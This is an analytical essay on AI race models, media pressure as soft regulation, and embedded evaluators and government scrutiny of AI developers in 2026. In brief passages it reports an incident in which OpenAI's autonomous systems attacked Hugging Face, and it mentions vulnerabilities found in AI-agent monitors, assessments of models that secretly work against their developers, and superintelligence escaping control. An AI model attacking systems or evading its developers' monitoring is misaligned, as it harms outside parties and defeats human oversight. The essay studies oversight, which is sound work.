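Katzke and Futerman give an example in which awareness of danger alone fails to stop a race. In it, the United States thinks that building a superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20% chance that China will build one, which it regards as equally bad. A government that cared only about national survival would go ahead. It would hold back if it thought the chance of China building one was below 10%, so reassurance about China could persuade it to hold back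 even though awareness of the danger did not.

They think outsiders could check an agreement fairly well, because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that are hard to hide. They see a lack of political will as the bigger obstacle. If they are right, public opinion could be important, because it can make leaders want an agreement.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic. In its model, a catastrophe would hurt both sides, and this shared loss cancels out when each side decides whether to move first. This is clearest if a country thinks that someone will build the technology anyway and that the danger will be the same whoever does. Its restraint would then save nobody and would only affect who gets the prize. Whether awareness of danger can stop a race therefore depends largely on whether developers think their restraint would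 make a disaster less likely.

### Races in which developers can respond to each other

Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety levels once. In two recent papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, developers can watch each other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can race, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed speed, g, on a scale where 1 is the fastest that either firm can develop its AI. If the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

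A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarises how dangerous it is to race:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a joint slowdown.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing (slowing down so that safety can keep up) are possible equilibria.
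- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing remains an equilibrium but racing at all times does not.

The lower threshold is the extra profit growth from racing when both firms race, and the upper threshold is the extra profit growth for a firm whose rival does not respond. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. In one of the paper's examples the hazard is 0.9, so both firms would be better off pacing. Yet a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately.

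If firms act on the danger they perceive, growing awareness could change their behavior in steps. In this example, raising the perceived hazard from 0.2 to 0.4 would change nothing, but raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 would make a joint slowdown possible, though not certain. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took account of the harm to everyone else. Laws or customers that made them do so could therefore help even if nobody's estimate of the danger changed. Public support for safety research could also help, because faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain.

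When firms can respond to each other, information about rivals becomes much more useful. If a firm can hide its progress for a time L, it can race secretly while its rival paces and build a lead of L(1 − g) before the rival notices. With g = 0.5, two years of secrecy would give it a lead worth a year of full-speed development. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access, could shorten this delay. In the 2013 model, a firm that saw a close rival had a reason to undercut it, but here a firm that can see its rival's progress can slow down without fear of a secret sprint.

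Being able to see what a rival is doing can still make a race harder to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can never restart once they stop, and neither is sure that the other is rational enough to stop. If trust in the rival's rationality is low, they race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race until disaster, and with high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring can at first make an early stop harder, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop. As detection becomes faster still, an early stop becomes possible again. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said in January 2026 that they would prefer a pause if everyone joined it. Statements like these could build trust, but a reckless firm could easily make them too.

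Trust becomes harder to build as more firms join the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match or surpass people at a wide range of intellectual tasks. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Past a critical number, firms keep racing even though they would expect, on average, to lose by achieving AGI. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda said they do this "because other firms are racing." A disaster would also hurt a firm that had dropped out, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

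The same logic explains how an executive can sincerely warn about AI, ask for regulation and keep spending billions on development. It also means that frightening executives may not slow them down when many firms are competing. In the model, a firm that credibly commits to caution leads its rivals to slow down too, and a cautious public project could do the same. Extra money for each firm makes an AGI disaster less likely when there are few firms and more likely when there are many, so voters who push to cut AI companies' funding could raise the risk when there are few firms.

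*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits what it calls the racing hurdle into three parts: impatience, the danger that a developer imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. Public pressure could hold developers responsible for the danger they impose, but the contest would remain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) offers more hope that countries might choose a moratorium out of self-interest. It assigns a safety level of 0.85 to racing and 1 to a moratorium, and lets the size of the winner's advantage vary. If coming second in a safe race carried no disadvantage, racing would only add danger. A public that thought the winner would share the benefits would therefore have less reason to demand a race.

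### Objections to race models

Nobody has measured enmity, capability or the return on recklessness for any real developer, which is the most practical objection to this work. The 80% chance of disaster in the two-team example illustrates how the parts of the model interact and is not a forecast. The directions of the effects are more useful, but some of them differ between models, including the effects of information and of the size of the lead.

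The assumption that every gain in safety requires an equal loss of speed is also doubtful. Some safety work makes a product more useful, since customers don't want an assistant that ignores instructions or leaks their data. A participant in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the 2013 paper, makes a similar point about computer systems that malicious programs can take over. The trade-off is most plausible for precautions that customers can't see, such as months of extra testing before a release.

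The models also differ in who is harmed by a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster in the 2013 model hurts every firm equally. By contrast, in *To regulate or not* (2019), developers that ignore safety move faster and save money, but bear the risk themselves. This assumption fits a scandal or product failure better than human extinction. A developer that would bear the whole loss has a strong reason to be careful even if its rivals are not, and public anger at the company responsible could strengthen that reason. If the loss falls on everyone, a careless developer's mistake can still harm a careful one.

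Other participants in the online discussion complain that the 2013 model is not specific to AI and could equally describe bioengineering or a superweapon. A defender concedes that it fits many problems but thinks it fits AI most naturally, because success would bring enormous benefits and failure would be equally drastic. Another participant notes that AI companies gain from being ahead throughout the race, not only from reaching superintelligence first. Customers and investors therefore have many chances to reward or punish a developer along the way, but the developer also has many reasons to hurry.

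A real lab might also invest far more in safety if its leaders came to believe that their current or near-term work could threaten humanity's survival, as one commenter points out in the discussion. Assuming a fixed safety level rules out this change, and so may overstate the danger of the race. But leaders can also become more reckless as the finish approaches, especially if they are alarmed by a rival's progress.

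## Can publicity make safety pay for a developer?

Most race models leave out customers and the journalists who cover developers, though both could penalize carelessness long before anyone builds superintelligence. Soft regulation is pressure on developers through reputation and lost business instead of law. It can begin before a legislature acts, but it works only if people can tell which developers are careful and act on that knowledge.

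### A game between users, developers and the media

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models a market without a regulator. In each round, one user meets one developer, which makes either a safe product or an unsafe one. A safe product costs more to make, and the developer earns money only if the user adopts the product. The user gains from a safe product and loses from an unsafe one, but she can't see which she is getting.

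Some users always adopt, some never do, and others follow the media. Bad media is free, but its advice is no better than a coin flip. Good media charges for its reports, and each report is correct with probability q. Over time, users and developers each copy their most successful peers.

The table uses numbers from one of the paper's simulations, multiplied by ten. Adoption is worth 4 to the developer, and safety costs it 1. A product is worth 4 to the user if it is safe and −8 if it is unsafe. Good media costs 0.5 and is right 90% of the time.

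| User's strategy | User's payoff, safe product | User's payoff, unsafe product | Developer's payoff, safe product | Developer's payoff, unsafe product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopts | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Always adopts | 4 | −8 | 3 | 4 |
| Follows bad media | 2 | −4 | 1 | 2 |
| Follows good media | 3.1 | −1.3 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

Suppose every user follows good media. A safe developer wins the user whenever the report is correct, so it earns qb − c on average, where b is the benefit of adoption and c is the cost of safety. An unsafe developer wins her only when the report is wrong, so it earns (1 − q)b. Safety pays if qb − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to

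(2q − 1)b > c.

With a benefit of 4 and a cost of 1, reports must be right more than 62.5% of the time (q > 0.625). With a cost of 2, they must be right more than 75% of the time. If reports are no better than chance, 2q − 1 is zero, and the developer never gains from safety, however valuable the customers are.

Safety benefits the developer on average once more than about 31% of users follow good media. In the table, the developer gains a net 2.2 from safety with each user who follows good media, and loses the 1 it spent on safety with any other user. People who refuse all AI don't help in this model, because they punish careful and careless developers alike.

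### Why vigilance decays

Users benefit from paying for reports only when enough developers are unsafe. If every developer is safe, a user who adopts everything gets a payoff of 4, while one who follows good media gets 3.1, because she pays for the reports and one in ten wrongly warns her off a safe product. With the numbers in the table, users do better without reports once more than about 88% of developers are safe. Making the reports free would raise this threshold only to about 95%, because there would still be false alarms.

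When enough users stop checking, unsafe developers profit again, and the harm they do makes reports worth buying again. In the simulations, vigilance and safety keep rising and falling, and the market never settles into a state where every developer is safe. Such cycles are tolerable when careless products do small harms that prompt users to check, but much less so if the first serious lapse could be a catastrophe.

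Reports are also of little use when almost every developer is unsafe. When fewer than about 30% of developers are safe, users do better to avoid AI altogether, and developers then have no reason to improve. In one comparison, a market that began with 50% safe developers went into cycles, but one that began with 45% collapsed until every developer was unsafe and nobody used their products. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried almost 1.2 million starting points, and 38.6% of them led to collapse. In their simulations of small populations, the market could recover because users and developers occasionally experimented.

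*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who deal with the same developer repeatedly and can check on it at a cost. Suppose again that adoption is worth 4 and safety costs 1, and that a user who catches an unsafe developer never comes back. Over ten rounds, a safe developer earns 3 per round, while an unsafe one caught in the first round earns 4 once, an average of 0.4 per round. But if users trust it without checking, the unsafe developer earns 4 every round. A penalty larger than the cost of safety makes safety more profitable even then. If such penalties exist and checking costs little enough that users do it at least occasionally, the market can settle on safe products that many people use. Otherwise, either unsafe products spread or users give up on AI.

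### Investigating developers or their regulators

Good media always investigates in the 2025 model. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, instead treat journalists and other commentators as self-interested. A commentator can pay to investigate, or she can guess. A correct recommendation improves her reputation and a wrong one damages it. If every user follows her advice, investigating pays when

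p(g + l) > k,

where p is the chance that a guess is wrong, g is the reputation she gains by being right, l is the reputation she loses by being wrong, and k is the cost of investigating. If guesses are wrong half the time and investigating costs 5, g + l has to exceed 10. If only half of users pay attention, it has to exceed 20. Public awareness matters here because it gives reporters an audience. Few outlets will pay for a long investigation of a developer's safety practices if few readers care about them.

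Accurate reports about developers can make them safe without any regulation. Regulators then stop making an effort, which would leave users exposed if the reporting later got worse. Accurate reports about regulators give those that benefit from AI adoption a reason to do their job, because users adopt AI only where regulation is effective. Everyone keeps behaving well only if the fine for unsafe development is larger than the cost of safety and the regulator gains more from adoption than it spends on regulating.

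Balabanova and colleagues also had language models play the game. Copies of either GPT-4o or Mistral Large took all four roles for a single round, without communicating. As the theory predicted, commentators investigated when the reputational reward was high enough, and developers under investigation were mostly safe while regulators did nothing. When commentators investigated regulators instead, the regulators still mostly neglected their work, and developers behaved worse than predicted. Both language models are now old, and the researchers instructed them to maximise a stated payoff, so the experiment tests the logic of the game better than it tests how real journalists and executives behave.

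### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, thinks reputation can reward responsible companies as well as punish careless ones. The idea, called the race to the top, is that a developer's good practices spread because recruits, customers and media reward them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks her to tell the companies she turned down why. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and media sometimes have a similar effect.

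If this works, a rival that copies the practice stops losing recruits, and the industry becomes safer without putting anyone at a disadvantage. But a developer has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead, and staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Amodei acknowledges this tension and says Anthropic has handled it imperfectly.

One of his examples is the responsible scaling policy, Anthropic's commitment to take stricter security and deployment measures as its models become riskier. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, he said that the other companies all did the same within a few months, but *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an online essay, says Meta took 17 months. The timing also doesn't prove that anyone copied Anthropic. Dubach notes in *Two Anthropics* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have developed similar policies in parallel because they faced similar regulatory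 pressure. Still, even *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a critique of the company, grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

Competition has also weakened the original policy. Anthropic had said it would delay models that might pose unacceptable risks. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that in 2026 the company changed the policy so that it would no longer delay such models if it believed it was not ahead of its competitors. This fits the race models, in which pausing is viable only for a developer with a lead. It also means the reputational rewards for keeping the promise did not outweigh the fear of falling behind.

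In October 2026, Amodei answered a critic by listing nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost to Anthropic. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes several of them. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei thinks this delay probably gave up a large part of a lead of several months. He also said that rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it. These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic sometimes accepts commercial losses for safety. They do little to show that safety is profitable, since rivals would not use the safeguards as a selling point against Anthropic if customers valued them.

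### Recruits and employees

Amodei's account of hiring is first-hand, but he has an obvious stake in it, and little public data exists to test it. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes joining Anthropic in October 2024, largely out of a belief that its people understood the risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. Zarkesh left about three months before writing the letter, partly because it was no longer clear to Zarkesh that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. A reputation for safety therefore helped to recruit this employee, and doubts about it contributed to the departure. But Zarkesh adds that not many people leave.

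The letter also explains how employees who care about safety can end up favouring speed. If they think Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. This corresponds to enmity in the race models, though the motive is moral. A developer that recruits people for their concern about AI may also be recruiting people who especially fear another company winning.

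Employees can put pressure on their own companies without leaving. More than 600 Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, according to WrittenlyHub's *1.5 Million Users Are Quitting ChatGPT*. But signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, so the letter is better evidence that employees sympathized with Anthropic than that their companies would have trouble recruiting.

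### Customers

That dispute was also a test of customer pressure. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and on 27 February 2026 it lost its Pentagon contract, which was worth up to $200 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, 2026). OpenAI announced its own deal hours later (Axios, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026).

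In *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, Lee (2026) reports data from the app analytics firm Sensor Tower. On 28 February, US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% from the day before, and one-star reviews rose by 775%. Claude reached the top of Apple's US App Store that day, and on 2 March its US downloads overtook ChatGPT's for the first time.

The effect on OpenAI's total audience was much smaller. ChatGPT's daily US users were down 2% from the previous week, and its mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. The boycott campaign QuitGPT claimed that 1.5 million people had taken action, but ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt*. The claimed total would be about 0.2% of those users. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) reports that the campaign was still running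 in June.

Some of the switching would probably have happened anyway. Claude ranked 124th in the App Store on 28 January and had climbed about 100 places by 22 February, before the contract collapsed. Card data in The New Consumer's *Focus on AI* (2026) show spending on Claude accelerating around the end of 2025. Fortune (2026) reported in early February that ChatGPT was already losing market share to Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok.

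Paying customers readily leave AI providers. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study of US card payments in which between 20% and 45% of subscribers were still with the same provider after a year. But switching rose around major model releases, so customers may mostly be switching to get better products. Only 2.9% of consumers in the sample paid for AI, and the data exclude business contracts, whose buyers may have different priorities.

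Most people would lose little by joining a boycott. *What is Generative AI Worth?* asked US adults in March 2026 how much they would have to be paid to give up chatbots for a month. The median was $11.40, but the mean was $124.50, so a minority would want far more. These are probably heavy users, whom developers would most like to keep.

The February boycott was about surveillance and weapons, and it may have made the companies look more different than they were. Axios reports that the Pentagon had agreed to red lines in OpenAI's deal that were similar to Anthropic's. While still negotiating with the Pentagon, Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause, yet customers flocked to the company anyway. They rewarded a clear, well-publicised refusal and seem to have overlooked the weakened promise, which mattered more for superintelligence.

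In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (September 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues for a boycott on the grounds that developers are knowingly doing something irreversible and very dangerous without public consent. A boycott of every developer would not give any of them a reason to be safer than the others, but it could reduce the money available to all of them. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, having less money lowers the risk only when there are many firms.

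### Investors

Investors can regard a reputation for caution as a liability. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its position on safety. The warning had some basis, since Trump had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company" shortly before it lost the Pentagon contract.

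Campaigners also criticised the share sale, from the opposite direction. In November, petitioners argued that it was not worth risking the lives of loved ones (Combs, 2026, *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*). Ten days later, Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company that was losing allies in the safety movement. The campaign may have deterred some investors, but plenty of others were evidently willing to buy.

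### Reversals after press exposure

The clearest successes of publicity involve specific faults. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues give three examples:

- The news site Vox found that OpenAI's contracts barred departing employees from disparaging the company. OpenAI removed the clauses after the coverage.
- The Guardian reported that Apple's contractors were listening to private Siri recordings. Apple apologised and began asking users for permission.
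- Google's search AI suggested putting glue on pizza. Google improved the feature after the story spread.

None of these reversals required a company to delay a more capable system, so they show that publicity can work when the fix demands little of the company. The benefit of OpenAI's reversal may have outweighed what the company gave up, because former employees who can speak freely make reporting more accurate, which raises q for every later report in the media model.

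### Safety for show and dangers that buyers can't see

A developer can also spend money on looking safe. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which campaigners published before Anthropic's share sale, accuses the company of this, saying it "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its pledges. The Center for AI Safety announced its support for the statement in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The signatories range from people who want to halt superintelligence to Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of accelerating AI, so they agree more about Anthropic's branding than about the danger of superintelligence.

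A small change to the media model shows how much damage such branding could do. Suppose safe developers get favourable reports 90% of the time, and good publicity raises the rate for unsafe developers from 10% to 70%. The reward for safety is the gap between the safe and unsafe developers' rates multiplied by the benefit of adoption, so it falls from 3.2 to 0.8 and no longer covers a safety cost of 1.

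One reply is that expensive precautions are hard to fake. A company that cared only about appearances would probably have chosen a cheaper precaution than holding back its best model for four months. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic with bold stands at substantial cost, though he finds some of its other actions deeply disappointing. Journalists can hold a company to even an insincere promise, and embedded evaluators could make false claims harder to sustain.

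Harm to non-users is a problem even if the reports are accurate. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that the media model covers only harm to the person using the product. If an AI serves its user well but endangers everyone else, that user has no selfish reason to pay for a report on it. Cancelling her subscription would do almost nothing to prevent a superintelligence from escaping control. But people sometimes act on behalf of others. For example, most of those who deleted ChatGPT in February presumably did not expect autonomous weapons to target them.

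Customers are also much better at noticing faulty products than at noticing catastrophic risk. *Don't rely on a race to the top* gives the example of untrustworthy models, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to sell. Once one company fixes the problem, the other has to catch up. But a customer can't tell that a developer has skipped months of tests for loss of control, because the product works well until a disaster happens. If reports about such risks were right only 55% of the time, the reward for safety in the media model would be 0.4, less than half of what safety costs.

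Journalists could report on precautions instead, such as whether a developer publishes its risk assessments and keeps its promises. This would make negligence easier to recognise, but even careful companies may not know how to make superintelligence safe. Marcus quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, who wrote that the company is trying its best but does not yet have a plan to solve alignment (making an AI do what people intend) for superintelligence.

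Publicity also can't pressure every developer. A developer can ignore a bad reputation if it is funded by a government, has few consumers or needs few foreign recruits, and in the 2013 race model a single reckless winner is enough to cause a disaster. Companies have also weakened their voluntary pledges. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, argues in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) that the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn those pledges into law.

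## How does public attention change who watches AI developers?

Customers and journalists can judge a developer's precautions only if somebody outside the company has seen them. By December 2026, independent evaluators had agreements to work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and a federal agency had subpoenaed both companies. Public attention helped bring in some of these watchers, but several had started before the alarm of September 2026. The developers also still control much of what the public learns.

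### Why governments and critics would want to look inside

In Bostrom's 2014 account, intelligence agencies start watching AI projects once prestigious scientists believe that superintelligence is close. He expected that governments could follow the leading projects much more easily than they could find every project. A project that needs expensive equipment is hard to hide, but a small one could pass for ordinary software development unless skilled people read its code.

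The leading projects of 2026 run on enormous data centres, so governments know where they are. But a satellite photograph doesn't show what the models inside can do, or whether they follow their developers' instructions. Watchers can learn this only with the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand information.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom considers what happens when developers share what they know. If outsiders can see how capable AI is and how fast it is improving, they can plan for it and forecast its dangers better. Safety work would then probably get more money when it is most needed. A government could also nationalise a leading project more easily, because it could see when and where to step in. But publishing the science and the source code might make nationalisation harder, since developers in many countries could build similar systems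 and a government could not capture the technology by taking over one project.

Outsiders may also be better judges of safety. A developer that overrates its model's ability soon finds out because the model fails at the task, but one that overrates its model's safety may not find out until something goes wrong, so optimism and groupthink can last longer. Bostrom suggests that outsiders may also put relatively more effort into safety than a company's own staff, because safety benefits everyone while the staff have more to gain from a capable product. However, outsiders might dilute an unusually altruistic developer's focus on safety.

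There is some evidence that outsiders notice problems that a developer's own staff miss. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reported in March 2026 that one of its employees had spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar result at OpenAI, where a METR employee worked with someone from Redwood Research, another research group.

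Outside oversight doesn't require a developer to publish its algorithms, which would help rivals close behind it catch up. Bostrom favours partial openness, in which outsiders help with safety work and supervise a project's plans and goals. Embedded evaluators are an attempt at this.

Bostrom also describes a dispute about how many people should take part in the debate over advanced AI. Technocrats may worry that a wide public debate would produce more conflict than understanding. They can cite genetically modified organisms in Europe, a useful technology that might have met fewer obstacles if scientists and political elites had dominated the discussion. Supporters of direct democracy may answer that programmers, executives and officials have narrow interests of their own, and that too much is at stake to leave the decisions to them.

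Events in 2026 gave both sides some support. Public worry seems to have helped persuade two companies to promise evaluators much deeper access than before. But under the resulting arrangements, a few experts see the evidence and ask everyone else to trust them, which is closer to what the technocrats wanted.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and urged other leading developers to do the same. The pledge, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them.

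A METR team had begun this work by 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that they can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto, but Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive information.

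Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for a compromise in which evaluators see safety-relevant information on the public's behalf and share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic also works with the research group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

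METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, so public alarm did not start their relationship. METR had also assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes another METR project, to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It began on 12 August, a month before Amodei's pledge. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on it for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

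Public attention better explains what changed in the autumn. Reviewers went from conducting separate reviews to having a continuing presence, and Anthropic made a public promise that would be embarrassing to break.

An incident also changed what evaluators asked for. In the summer, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw a model only shortly before its release, after the company's own staff might have been using it for months.

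Gyges doubts that METR can restrain Anthropic, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to step aside.

Evaluators with friends at a company can evidently still criticize it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that its current models carried a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate and pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. It accepted the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since. The staffing problem may also ease, since METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. But METR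 can't make Anthropic change course, and Anthropic can turn its evaluators away, which a bank can't do to its supervisors.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Amodei's pledge on 12 September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that details of the Hugging Face attack had shaken the field, fears of catastrophe had caught the public's attention, and Anthropic had announced its own programme. These causes are hard to separate because they came so close together. Anthropic's announcement is the cause that Amodei's race to the top would predict, since a rival copied a safety practice, at least on paper.

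OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes most of the details of their work.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring systems |
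| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Saved versions of the model, and samples of its behaviour and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | A handful of models, their written reasoning, selected tests and safety documents |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Model internals |

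Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

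The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are more restrictive. The pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI approves the staff who take part. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can reveal which requests for access OpenAI refused. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

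Altman had promised "employee-like" access, but Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. Under that rule, an employee is unlikely to take a complaint about her managers to Apollo.

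OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Mowshowitz credits the company for voluntarily inviting credible assessors, but thinks the arrangement falls well short of Altman's pledge. Public attention may have been enough to get a quick promise, but OpenAI's own interests may have had more influence over the terms it negotiated two months later.

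### The White House Accord and federal scrutiny

OpenAI presents its assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. The companies promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports the first deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they have a common standard.

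How much the Accord reveals will depend on what each auditor is allowed to see, publish and redact. Two companies could both meet the deadline even if one gave its auditor far more freedom than the other. No law required the companies to sign, so public worry probably played a part, along with pressure from the administration and their wish to avoid stricter rules.

The government started examining models before the September alarm. In June, an executive order called for a voluntary scheme to give officials access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis published by Lawfare, argues that the resulting system works like a licence. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July.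 OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

This is closer to Bostrom's 2014 sequence than the other arrangements are, because the state acted on what a technology could do without waiting for a public outcry. The state has not nationalised a project, but it has shown that it can keep a model off the market. The public learns little from this kind of monitoring. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the scheme.

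The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can demand evidence without negotiating for access. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could be expensive and could lead it to change how it designs its models.

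The FTC generally keeps what it collects confidential unless it brings a case, so the companies' customers may wait a long time to learn what it finds. Its inquiry began in the summer, before the September alarm, and its interest in safety incidents suggests that the incidents mattered more than opinion polls. Congress has taken up the same events in public. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony about the Hugging Face attack and similar risks across the industry.

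### Disclosure and whistleblower rules

Some developers have to disclose information whether or not the public is paying attention. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union passed their disclosure rules before September 2026, so that month's alarm can't have caused them.

- California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish their safety frameworks, release a report with each new advanced model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days.
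- New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state.
- The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission's power to fine these developers began in August 2026.

Much of this information goes to officials rather than the public. California, for example, exempts incident reports from public records requests. It also lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, though they generally have to describe what kind of information they removed and why. METR has a comparable right to reveal redactions at Anthropic, but under an agreement rather than a law.

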